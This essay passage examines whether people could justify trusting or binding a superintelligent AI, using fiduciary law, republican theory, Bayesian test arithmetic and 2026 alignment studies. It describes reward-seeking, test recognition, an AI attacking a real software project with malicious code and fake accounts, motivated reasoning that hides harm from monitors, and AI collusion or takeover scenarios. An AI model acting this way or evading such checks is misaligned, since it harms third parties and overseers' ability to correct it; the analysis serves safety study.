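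Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might well dominate people but denies that this must be bad. In one imagined future, AI gives humanity such luxury that people become corrupt and decide to wipe out every civilisation that might threaten them. The plan succeeds unless the AI can act against human interests and stop it. The future in which the AI stops it is better, even though people are less free in it. Luck therefore thinks people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much as they can have under a power that interferes only when interfering is right. In a more ordinary example, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more.

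Luck's story shows that other goods can outweigh freedom from domination, but a power can usually prevent atrocities without being uncontrolled. The police can stop a murderer and still answer to the public, and Luck gets a different result only by imagining that the whole public wants the murder. The example of parents is also weaker than it looks, because Gheaus asks for the least dominating arrangement that still gives children what they need, and because children outgrow their parents' control.

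Luck also mentions a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he recommends, and suggests that Pettit's intuitions may conflict with Sparrow's. But Pettit was asking who could follow a republic's rules, which let citizens contest what officials do. An incorruptible official who follows those rules is in a very different position from one who is above them.

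Sparrow seems right that the relation would be one of domination, and Luck seems right that domination alone doesn't make it bad overall. But Luck's argument concerns an agent that is certain to be good, and Luck is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be such an agent. People deciding whether to build one can't be certain that it would be good. Binding its power would protect them if they had misjudged its goodwill, so even someone who doesn't value freedom for its own sake has a reason to bind it.

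Simpler systems might even reduce domination. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and doesn't get hungry or proud. If a program rations a town's water by published rules during a drought, nobody has to flatter the engineer. Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over whoever controls the algorithm, since otherwise it may only carry out its creators' will. Hamilton thinks social media already fails this condition, because companies can influence what users think and buy while users have almost no way to hold them to account.

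### Friends and services

The security expert Bruce Schneier is also more concerned about the people who control AI than about the AI itself. His *AI and Trust* distinguishes two things that people call trust. *Interpersonal trust* is trust in someone's intentions, as with a friend, and rests on morals and reputation. *Social trust* is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably, and rests mostly on laws and security technology. Someone can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the second arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery system. Social trust is a kind of reliance, because it works whether or not anybody feels goodwill.

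He predicts that people will confuse the two and take AI systems for friends when they are services. People already make this mistake with corporations, which encourage it with mascots and chatty social media accounts. AI will make the mistake easier, since an assistant talks like a person and may have intimate information about its user. It may also be a "double agent" that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid the company behind it. The friendly conversation will hide how powerful that company is, and people may have no choice but to entrust themselves to its system.

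There is some evidence for the prediction. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites research by De Freitas and colleagues in which active users of an AI companion rated their bond with it closer than their bond with their closest human friend. After an undisclosed update changed how the companion behaved, the share of posts about mental health in the users' online community rose roughly fivefold. These users were clearly attached to the companion, but that doesn't prove they were confused about what it was, because people can know that something is a product and still grieve when it changes.

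Schneier wants governments to regulate the organisations that control AI, through transparency and safety laws with penalties large enough to matter. He also wants models that the public builds and controls, and legal duties for AI companies like those of doctors and lawyers. He thinks countries that regulate the AI instead of the people behind it are repeating the mistake of confusing services with friends, because some human is always responsible for what an AI does. He adds, "Maybe that won't be true forever", and it is no longer true of the town once the company that built its AI has closed.

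### Duties for the stronger party

The duties Schneier has in mind are fiduciary. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, exercises discretion over interests central to the welfare of someone who can't adequately protect himself. Baier's difficulty with contracts was that a weaker party can't list in advance everything a stronger one should do. Fiduciary law avoids the need for a list by leaving the stronger party its discretion and regulating how, and for whose benefit, that party may use it.

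Lange applies this law to AI assistants that people use for weeks or months, and he places the duties on the developer. The developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and can change any of this later. Users can't inspect the training or verify whose interests the system serves, and they come to rely on it more as they tell it more. To be a fiduciary, a party must have discretion over someone's welfare and must have undertaken to act in that person's interest, and the person must reasonably rely on this undertaking. Discretion alone isn't enough, since employers have it over their staff.

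Lange argues that developers give such an undertaking through design, though none signs one. An assistant built for advice or companionship presents itself as attentive and concerned for the user, which invites the user to rely on the developer who maintains it. Fiduciary law typically treats such an undertaking as binding even if a contract disclaims it. So for Lange, the friendly manner that Schneier sees as a means of exploiting people obliges the developer not to exploit them.

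Four duties follow, and Lange turns each into a criterion for alignment.

| Duty | What the developer owes its users | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its own interests above theirs | Tuning an assistant to keep people talking when this is bad for them |
| Care | Competent judgement, which includes finding out what it could find out | Failing to look for harms that build up over months and that no user could see in one conversation |
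| Good faith | To use its control only for purposes that fit the relationship | Remaking an assistant's character to suit the developer's own view of how people should use it |
| Candour | To disclose what they need to know to protect themselves | Changing a companion's personality without notice |

A developer can break these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under that conflict of interest. Republican theorists make a similar point about slavery when they argue that a master's kindness to a slave doesn't excuse the arrangement.

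Lange also borrows the law's procedure for such conflicts. The fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if she can, neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgement if she can't, and stop the activity if neither is possible. To neutralise a developer's interest in keeping users engaged, he proposes that the developer separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, arrange independent reviews, and record its reasons for each decision. He doubts that this is enough at present. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas a company that trains an assistant to increase engagement builds the conflict into the advice.

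Good faith is the most surprising of the duties. Suppose a developer decides that users would be better off if its assistant challenged them more. It expects to lose business, announces the change in advance and gives honest reasons, but the change overrides settings that some users had chosen. Lange thinks this is still a breach, even if the developer is right about what is good for users, because they never authorised it to decide that for them. This objection does not apply to changes that the law requires or that protect other people.

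*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes another proposal, in which the AI system itself would act strictly in its user's best interests while avoiding wrongdoing. The two proposals are compatible, but a loyal assistant offers limited protection if a disloyal company can retrain it. Lange's choice to place the duties on companies also makes sense because courts know how to give orders to companies. His reason, however, is that the duties belong to whoever exercises the relevant control. By that reasoning, they would pass to the AI once it had discretion that no developer could override, and courts have no experience of giving orders to such an AI.

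Lange limits his account to commercial systems that people choose to use, so it doesn't cover townspeople who were born under their AI. He acknowledges objections that Lina Khan and David Pozen made to an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that the platforms' conflicts of interest are structural, that enforcement would be difficult at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might crowd out stronger regulation. Lange answers by applying his proposed duties to fewer relationships and offering them as an addition to regulation.

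Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, complain that many AI systems "place moral demands on the vulnerable, not commitments undertaken by the powerful". Fiduciary duties do put commitments on the powerful. But Amugongo and colleagues also think that standards and audits alone can't produce trust, and that developers must earn it through long collaboration with the communities they affect. That is probably right, though a defender of binding power can reply that people need protection from power whether or not they come to trust it.

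### Who binds the binder

A fiduciary's duties protect people only if a court can enforce them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI with legal authority over a limited domain and far greater abilities than its overseers. He finds fiduciary theory the most accommodating of the theories he examines, because it doesn't require the governed to choose who governs them. But the gap in ability also undermines this theory more than the others, since beneficiaries must still be able to assess the fiduciary's performance and end the relationship.

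Existing institutions have several checks that can compensate for one another. A central bank may be hard to understand, but its governors have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace them. But these checks all require overseers who can judge the bank's work for themselves. Overseers who can't judge an AI's work won't understand its reasons, won't know whether its answers are any good, and won't know when to replace it, so the checks fail together. Republican theorists normally respond to domination by redesigning the institution, but Rost points out that this remedy "loses its target" if the domination comes from the difference in ability itself.

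The town could try to appoint an inspector able to stop its AI. If the inspector is much weaker than the AI, the AI can get round it. If it is equally strong, it could seize the waterworks itself, so the town needs a second inspector to watch the first, and a third to watch the second. Wherever the series ends, the town depends on the last inspector behaving well without being forced to. People would then be trusting that inspector, or resigned to it, so binding the AI would only have moved the original problem to the inspector.

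This regress is much older than AI. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier warns that a new system for catching corrupt legislators might need overseers of its own. She also notes that legal rights protect weak nations only if strong ones cooperate in respecting them. But she didn't think the problem was hopeless, and her lectures contain the beginnings of several replies.

#### Dividing the power

Inspectors who watch one another don't need a final inspector above them. Baier's example is the United States Constitution, under which Congress, the president and the courts restrain one another. She thinks the design of these positions makes rulers relatively trustworthy, without much insight into their motives. The system still requires some trust, because Supreme Court judges serve for life during "good behaviour" and no special police force watches for lapses. Penalties can also fall on the wrong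 target. Voters may remove a congressman who takes bribes, but the people who bribed him can bribe his successor. Similarly, retiring an AI that cheated its users might make little difference to a company that profited from the cheating.

Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different objectives might check one another, and that any workable proposal would probably need something like this. How much this helps depends on how different the systems really are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three AIs overlooks a particular abuse one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it only one time in a thousand. If similar training has given them the same blind spot, all three may overlook it nearly one time in ten.

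The AIs might also make a deal with one another at the town's expense. The branches of a government are made up of people who are roughly equal in ability and have to live under the laws they make. A balance of power among AIs that need nothing from people would protect each AI from the others, but it would protect the town only if at least one AI had some reason to take its side.

#### Committing early

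People could impose limits while they are still the stronger party. Rost examines an arrangement in which a constitution confines the AI to a specified domain, lets human institutions override it, and requires them to renew its authority periodically. Early limits have the advantage that whatever enforces them need not be as clever as the AI. A locked door can hold a prisoner who is far more intelligent than his guards. Similarly, the town could keep a valve that only a person can turn, by hand.

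Such limits are hard to maintain. Rost expects legislatures to give the AI more and more power because it has done so well with what it already has. In a crisis it may exceed its powers, and people will forgive it if the result is good. The boundaries between domains are also vague. A council whose AI runs the water supply well may add the sewers, then the power station, and each vote will be democratic and sensible. If turning the valve would cut off the town's only water, the AI may doubt that the council would ever do it, and the threat would then restrain the AI very little.

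#### Disempowering oneself

Baier says that the strong can "selectively disempower themselves" to avoid being corrupted by their own power. Parents do this when they appoint godparents to supervise them, and people do it when they bind themselves with solemn vows. She also finds the idea in the handshake, which she traces to a Roman custom in which two men gripped each other by the elbow so that neither could use his strong right arm.

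In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the institution worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to give his power back, and would have faced consequences if he hadn't. A superintelligence might not meet any of these conditions.

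It could still choose to give power away, for instance by handing the town the only keys to the reservoir. If it could take the keys back whenever it liked, little would have changed, since a master who promises not to interfere still has the power to. If it couldn't, the townspeople would have gained real antipower, but they might be unable to tell whether it had kept a spare set. It would also hand over the keys only if it already had a motive to, and binding it was meant to avoid depending on its motives.

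An AI still needs goodwill, or some other motive, to give up power in the first place, but binding itself can shorten the time people have to depend on that motive. If it gives up power once, without secretly keeping a way to take it back, it protects people against whatever it later comes to want. An unbound AI can't offer that protection, even by behaving well every day. Companies and governments can bind themselves in the same way, with much less doubt about whether they have secretly kept a way out, because courts, rivals and voters are still strong enough to hold them to it.

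## Whether evidence could justify trust in a more capable agent

A town that gives an AI the only keys to its reservoir, even for a day, needs some reason to think the AI won't misuse them. People usually come to trust an engineer or a babysitter through a record of good behaviour, but such a record may be very weak evidence when the agent is more capable than the people judging it, because an agent with bad motives could have produced the same one.

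### How sure people would have to be

Suppose the council is considering whether to close its laboratory and leave the water entirely to the AI, with no way back. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is trustworthy, *G* what the town gains by handing over if it is, and *L* what the town loses if it isn't. If keeping the present arrangements costs nothing, the council should hand over only when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

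*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), have to exceed *L*/*G*. Bob, the lung specialist who gained 10 from a correct reading and lost 40 from a wrong one, only has to be more than 80% confident in his system. The town would get slightly better water and save the cost of a laboratory, but it could lose its water supply permanently. If *L* is 10,000 times *G*, the council has to be more than 99.99% confident.

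The threshold is lower if refusing the AI would also do harm, and much lower if the council can reverse its decision. If the worst outcome is one bad summer before somebody switches the AI off, *L* might be only ten times *G*, and odds of 10 to 1 would be enough. Evidence that justifies relying on a system people can still remove may therefore be a thousand times too weak to justify relying on an irremovable one.

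Strictly speaking, this is a threshold for reliance, but once the AI's motives are the town's only protection, relying on the AI comes close to trusting it.

### How far testing can go

By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds that an AI is trustworthy by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the AI is trustworthy than if it isn't. A council that starts 90% confident that the AI is trustworthy has odds of 9 to 1. To reach 10,000 to 1, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,111.

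Suppose trustworthy agents pass a test 99% of the time and untrustworthy ones 90% of the time, since even an agent with bad motives usually has no reason to misbehave. Each pass multiplies the odds that the agent is trustworthy by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If the tests are independent, the council can multiply these ratios together, and 74 passes in a row bring the odds just over the threshold. The number of passes needed depends heavily on how often untrustworthy agents pass.

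| How often untrustworthy agents pass | Likelihood ratio of one pass | Independent passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 74 |
| 98% | 1.01 | 691 |
| 99% | 1 | No number is enough |

Making the test harder for untrustworthy agents therefore helps far more than repeating an easy one. Repetition also gives a trustworthy agent more chances to fail, so its chance of passing all 74 tests is only 48%. A single failure divides the odds that the agent is trustworthy by ten, and it takes about 24 more passes to make up for that.

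An untrustworthy agent that can recognise tests belongs at the bottom of the table, because it can behave well whenever it notices one. If it passes as often as a trustworthy agent would, a pass is no evidence of trustworthiness. It might even pass more often. If untrustworthy agents passed 99.9% of the time and trustworthy agents slightly less often, each pass would count very slightly against the AI.

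The figure of 74 also depends on the tests being independent, so that an untrustworthy agent that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. That is hardly ever true of repeated tests on one AI system, because whatever allows it to recognise one test will probably help it recognise others. Suppose that 1% of untrustworthy agents recognise every test and pass as often as trustworthy ones, while the other 99% pass 90% of the time as before. After 74 passes, the council has nearly ruled out that the agent is one of the 99%, and most of its remaining doubt is about the 1%. The odds that the agent is trustworthy are about 830 to 1, compared with 10,400 to 1 if the tests were independent. More passes will never raise them above 900 to 1. To reach 10,000 to 1 by testing, the council would already have to know that fewer than one untrustworthy agent in 1,111 could recognise every test. It is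 hard to see how anyone could know that about an agent more capable than its testers.

### Models that follow their grader

Ordinary training can produce an agent like this. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, the two kinds of model behave identically, so both are equally likely to pass a test (a likelihood ratio of 1).

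To distinguish a model acting to please its grader from one acting for its users' sake, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, rather than putting the grader's preferences in the prompt, where a capable model might recognise the test. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. The researchers included this conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might assume that its users shared them, and follow them for the users' sake.

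Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used saved versions from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations in which the two sides disagreed over trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks.

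The researchers checked the method on other models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. The results still don't show how the released o3 would behave, because the tested versions had no safety training. Both sets of documents also made the early version more honest, probably because they discussed honesty so much. The gap between copies is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

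A model might also seek reward only as a means to another goal, like the town AI that behaves well to avoid retraining. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model would have no reason to keep satisfying its graders once they could no longer affect its goals.

But their experiment also counts against complete pessimism. They found a difference between two kinds of model that look the same on ordinary tests, which is what the council needs to do. They could do this because they had copies of the model and could change its beliefs without it detecting the change. Researchers could do neither with an AI that had escaped correction, and they may lose the ability to change a model's beliefs undetected before then. In transcripts the researchers selected, one model recognised that a conflict between graders and users was a test, and it sided with the users because it reasoned that graders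 would reward this.

### Replaying an attack

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked an unrelated software project. Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but AISI had left the model connected to the internet. The model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

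Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for the institute to find out whether correcting this mistake would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, then let the model continue while another program simulated the responses to its actions.

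When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 separately, about four edits were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But with 16 edits it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. People therefore can't predict what an AI will do just by asking it about right and wrong, because it could give the right answer and still act against it, as Mythos 5 did.

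The institute then tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't try, the institute read its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
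| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but their reasoning differs, and that difference matters for predicting what a more capable successor would do. An agent that stops because it can't create an email account may carry on once it can. OpenAI's later models attacked more often than GPT-5.5, and the researchers think growing capability may partly explain this.

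Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The newer models may have learned to respect other people's property or to notice when they are being tested, and either would produce a score near zero. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

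Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. The institute still advises evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, partly because some models also think they are in a simulation during real use. This seems right, so an attack in a suspected simulation is a reason to worry about an AI, even though restraint in a suspected test provides little reassurance.

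### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the independent evaluator METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but that reason won't last as models improve. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

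The review was relatively lightweight. It drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Limited ability reduces *L* in the formula but doesn't raise *p*. An agent's inability to do much harm is therefore no reason to trust it with more access, especially if its abilities are growing. In November, METR assessed how far the same company's models could speed up AI research, and this time it had extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People who rely on AI because it can't yet do much harm will need a different reason fairly soon.

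### What could tell the agents apart

The council needs evidence that a trustworthy AI would produce but an untrustworthy one wouldn't, even if it knew somebody was watching. Researchers can look for this evidence in three main places.

#### Inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, and can find things the model never writes down. Højmark and colleagues describe two results from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers located an internal representation of the grader. When they pushed the model's activity away from it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation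 was affecting what the model did.

Evidence from a model's internal activity is the most promising kind, because an agent that controls its behaviour may have much less control over that activity. But knowing whether a model represents its grader isn't enough to predict what it would do if it controlled a reservoir, just as a person who never thinks about the police might be honest or might be a thief who doesn't expect to be caught. Failing to find a bad motive is also weak evidence unless the method would probably have found one. Researchers can measure that only on models whose motives they already know, and these are mostly models they have deliberately misaligned.

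Written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, but it can mislead even when the model isn't hiding anything. In the institute's replays, models that went ahead with an attack explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. The clearly bad arguments all supported continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of *motivated reasoning*, and warn that a monitor reading it might find nothing wrong, because the reasoning makes the attack look harmless.

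#### The training process

If people knew that a model's training was very unlikely to have produced bad motives, they could start with much better odds than 9 to 1 and would need less evidence from the tests. Developers do argue this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely in its models. It bases this claim on the tests in its alignment assessment, the company's experience with earlier models, and an examination of how the company trained the current ones. The examination of training alone supports only the claim that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

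Several moderately good arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. If earlier models recognised the company's tests without the company noticing, its experience with those models is misleading for the same reason as its current assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

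Even a complete record of what developers rewarded in training wouldn't show whether a model has the motives they intended. A reward-seeking model earns as much reward as one with the intended motives, so training doesn't favour either. Outsiders usually know less than such a record would tell them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game the benchmarks.

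#### Real stakes

An agent can't fake good behaviour indefinitely if it has real chances to misbehave and wants to take them. Developers therefore learn something from what models do outside tests, or in tests that turn out to affect real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during an evaluation. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

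That number is impressive, but very few of the transcripts can have offered a model the chance to gain lasting power that nobody could take back. An agent waiting for such a chance would behave well in all the others. Anthropic also used one Claude model to look for misconduct by others, which is reasonable with so many transcripts but depends on the reviewer being reliable. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

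The council could pretend to give the AI irrevocable control and see whether it gives in to temptation. The result means little if the AI sees through the pretence, and a test that convinces an agent more capable than its testers may have to give it real control.

### Putting the evidence together

Developers need not rely on a single method to detect misalignment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes using about half a dozen largely independent ones, including interpretability and monitoring after release. When developers find a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.

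Suppose each of six methods misses an untrustworthy agent one time in four and gives a trustworthy one a clean result 99% of the time. If the methods are independent, six clean results have a likelihood ratio of about 3,900, well above 1,111. Methods that work differently are also more likely to be independent than 74 tests of the same sort, since an agent that recognises a staged temptation may not be able to disguise its internal activity. But if one untrustworthy agent in a hundred can get past all six, the ratio stays below 100, however well the methods catch the others.

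The essay acknowledges that going back and trying again creates a further problem. Developers change the training in response to what the methods found, and the change may remove the misalignment or only the sign of it. A clean result on the tenth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than one on the first, though it would be almost as strong if each attempt produced an unrelated new model. After enough attempts, developers may have selected a model whose misalignment their methods can't detect. The essay suggests that developers with a full set of excellent methods might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with two or three methods even a handful of repetitions could be too many.

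The essay argues that detection is feasible partly because there have been essentially no naturally occurring cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would know about the cases that nobody could catch. The essay's better argument is that, to escape detection, an AI of roughly human ability would have to keep every trace of its intentions out of its reasoning and internal activity, and tell real opportunities from a great many artificial ones, while people regularly checked its work.

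That argument is about AI systems at roughly the level of human experts, and the essay doesn't extend it to much stronger ones. A system far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the methods in ways no human tester had thought of. The evidence is therefore weaker for more capable systems, where people need it most. People could use each generation of AI to check the next, but *p* would then have to hold at every step. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* treats a system's trustworthiness as relative to a time, which matters over a long chain of steps. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of preserving trustworthiness, the chance that all ten do is about 90%, which is where the council began. Ending at 10,000 to 1 would require each step to have no more than about a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong.

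Evidence could in principle justify trusting a more capable agent, because the formula allows a likelihood ratio of 1,111 or more. But good behaviour alone can't provide evidence that strong once the agent can recognise tests, and as of 2026 no method of inspecting a model's internals comes close to providing it either.

### Experts nobody can follow

People often defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow, so these standards may seem too strict. When an astronomer predicts an eclipse to the minute, people who know no astronomy can check whether she was right. If she was, they have some reason to believe her about things they can't check, such as the temperature of a distant star. Her rivals can also follow her calculations, and they have a motive to look for mistakes.

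Sometimes the only available check on experts is review by other experts. Engineers who design a store for nuclear waste make predictions about the next hundred thousand years, and nobody alive today will find out whether they were right. Everyone else has to depend on other engineers to examine the design, preferably including some who work for its opponents.

It is rational to defer to an expert whose reasoning one can't follow if her judgement is likely to be better than one's own and there is good evidence of this, from her results or her rivals, that she doesn't control. The evidence has to be stronger when people have more to lose. If she could gain from giving a wrong answer, there also has to be evidence that she is honest. An astronomer has no reason to lie about an eclipse, but a financial adviser with an excellent record of predicting the market might still recommend a bad pension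 because it pays her a commission.

Human experts can recognise tests too. A treasurer who means to steal may keep perfect books for years until the sum is worth taking. Charities are still right to employ treasurers, but they have advantages that the council lacks. There have been enough treasurers for people to have a fair idea of how few steal. The council's 9 to 1 odds were invented, and there are no earlier superhuman agents from which to estimate better ones. Somebody who starts at even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 10,000 to reach the threshold, while somebody who starts at 999 to 1 needs only about 10. Two such people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to hand over control. A charity that is wrong about its treasurer also loses only its savings, and it can take her to court.

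An AI can meet the standard for experts on some subjects long before others. If it predicts how much chlorine next week's water will need, the town can measure the result. Robertson defends trusting unexplained AI on a sound inductive basis, and the case for doing so is strong for advice like this. But suppose the AI recommends demolishing the old waterworks because the town will never need it again. It may take 50 years to find out whether that was right, and the only rivals able to follow the reasoning may be other AIs with similar training. The council could reasonably take the advice about chlorine and refuse the advice about the waterworks, even if the same AI gave both and expressed equal confidence in them.

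## Which notion alignment research needs

When the AI sets next week's chlorine level, the town can reverse its decision. If the town demolishes its old waterworks, the AI will be able to cut off the water, even if the council still makes every decision. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, proposed names for these two changes. A *decision handoff* lets AI systems make the decisions, either formally or because the people in charge approve whatever the systems recommend. A *trust handoff* puts AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm if they chose to.

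### Two kinds of handoff

A programmer who lets an AI model write most of her code makes a small trust handoff, since the model could plant security holes that she wouldn't notice. She makes a small decision handoff if she also stops choosing how to organise the files, tells the model her general goal, and accepts each suggestion unless it is obviously absurd.

The group's large examples come from its scenario *AI 2027*. In September 2027 of the scenario, a company runs many thousands of copies of Agent-4, a system far better than people at programming and hacking. Agent-4 helps secure the network it runs on, advises the company's leaders, and is designing its own successor. Human executives are still in charge, but if Agent-4 is disloyal, they have probably lost the company, and perhaps everyone else has lost too. The large decision handoff comes in July 2028. A system called Safer-4, which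 obeys a human oversight committee, negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection. Its members used to object, but each time Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they ended up agreeing.

A decision handoff can also happen through advice. A president who makes every decision himself but gets all his briefings from an AI may only be choosing among the options the AI gives him.

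The group explains why the two handoffs need separate names by comparing them to a board hiring a chief executive for a fast-growing charity. Some candidates might lie to the board, push out directors who oppose them, and prove impossible to dismiss. Another candidate would never do any of this and would obey every order, but she likes risk more than the board does, or has a different idea of what the charity is for. The board could safely give her the keys and the bank account, and still be wrong to let her set the charity's direction.

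People might make a trust handoff because they want an AI's decisions and can't get them without giving it power. For instance, two countries racing toward superintelligence might each put AI in charge of military strategy because they expect it to handle the crisis better than they would. They might also want AI systems to enforce a treaty if neither side trusts the other's leaders to keep their word. The group expects powerful people to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. AIs might then be able to take over the world while humans were still slowing them down on problems the AIs could solve better. But the group isn't confident about this, and the charity's board shows why such a period might be sensible.

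### Whether the word "trust" belongs here

A trust handoff makes people vulnerable to AIs, but they may respond with trust, resignation or terror. So the group is wrong to infer that if AIs could ruin people and don't, people are trusting them not to. Baier's shoppers went on exposing themselves to harm from other customers after they had stopped trusting them.

One critic of the group's draft similarly objected that the word "trust" has misleading implications. All the employees of a company could destroy it if they acted together, and the workers of a whole country could seize the shareholders' property, yet nobody would say that the shareholders had "handed off trust" to the working class. The critic also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust, and worried that someone could defend the weak claim that AIs running an automated economy could take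 over if they all coordinated, then talk as though a very risky handoff were inevitable.

The critic preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how carefully people have designed the checks and balances, and whether power is concentrated in one AI or spread among several that compete. People already think about human institutions this way. A board may be tempted to stop questioning a brilliant chief executive, and a country may be tempted to free its president from constraints so that the government works more efficiently.

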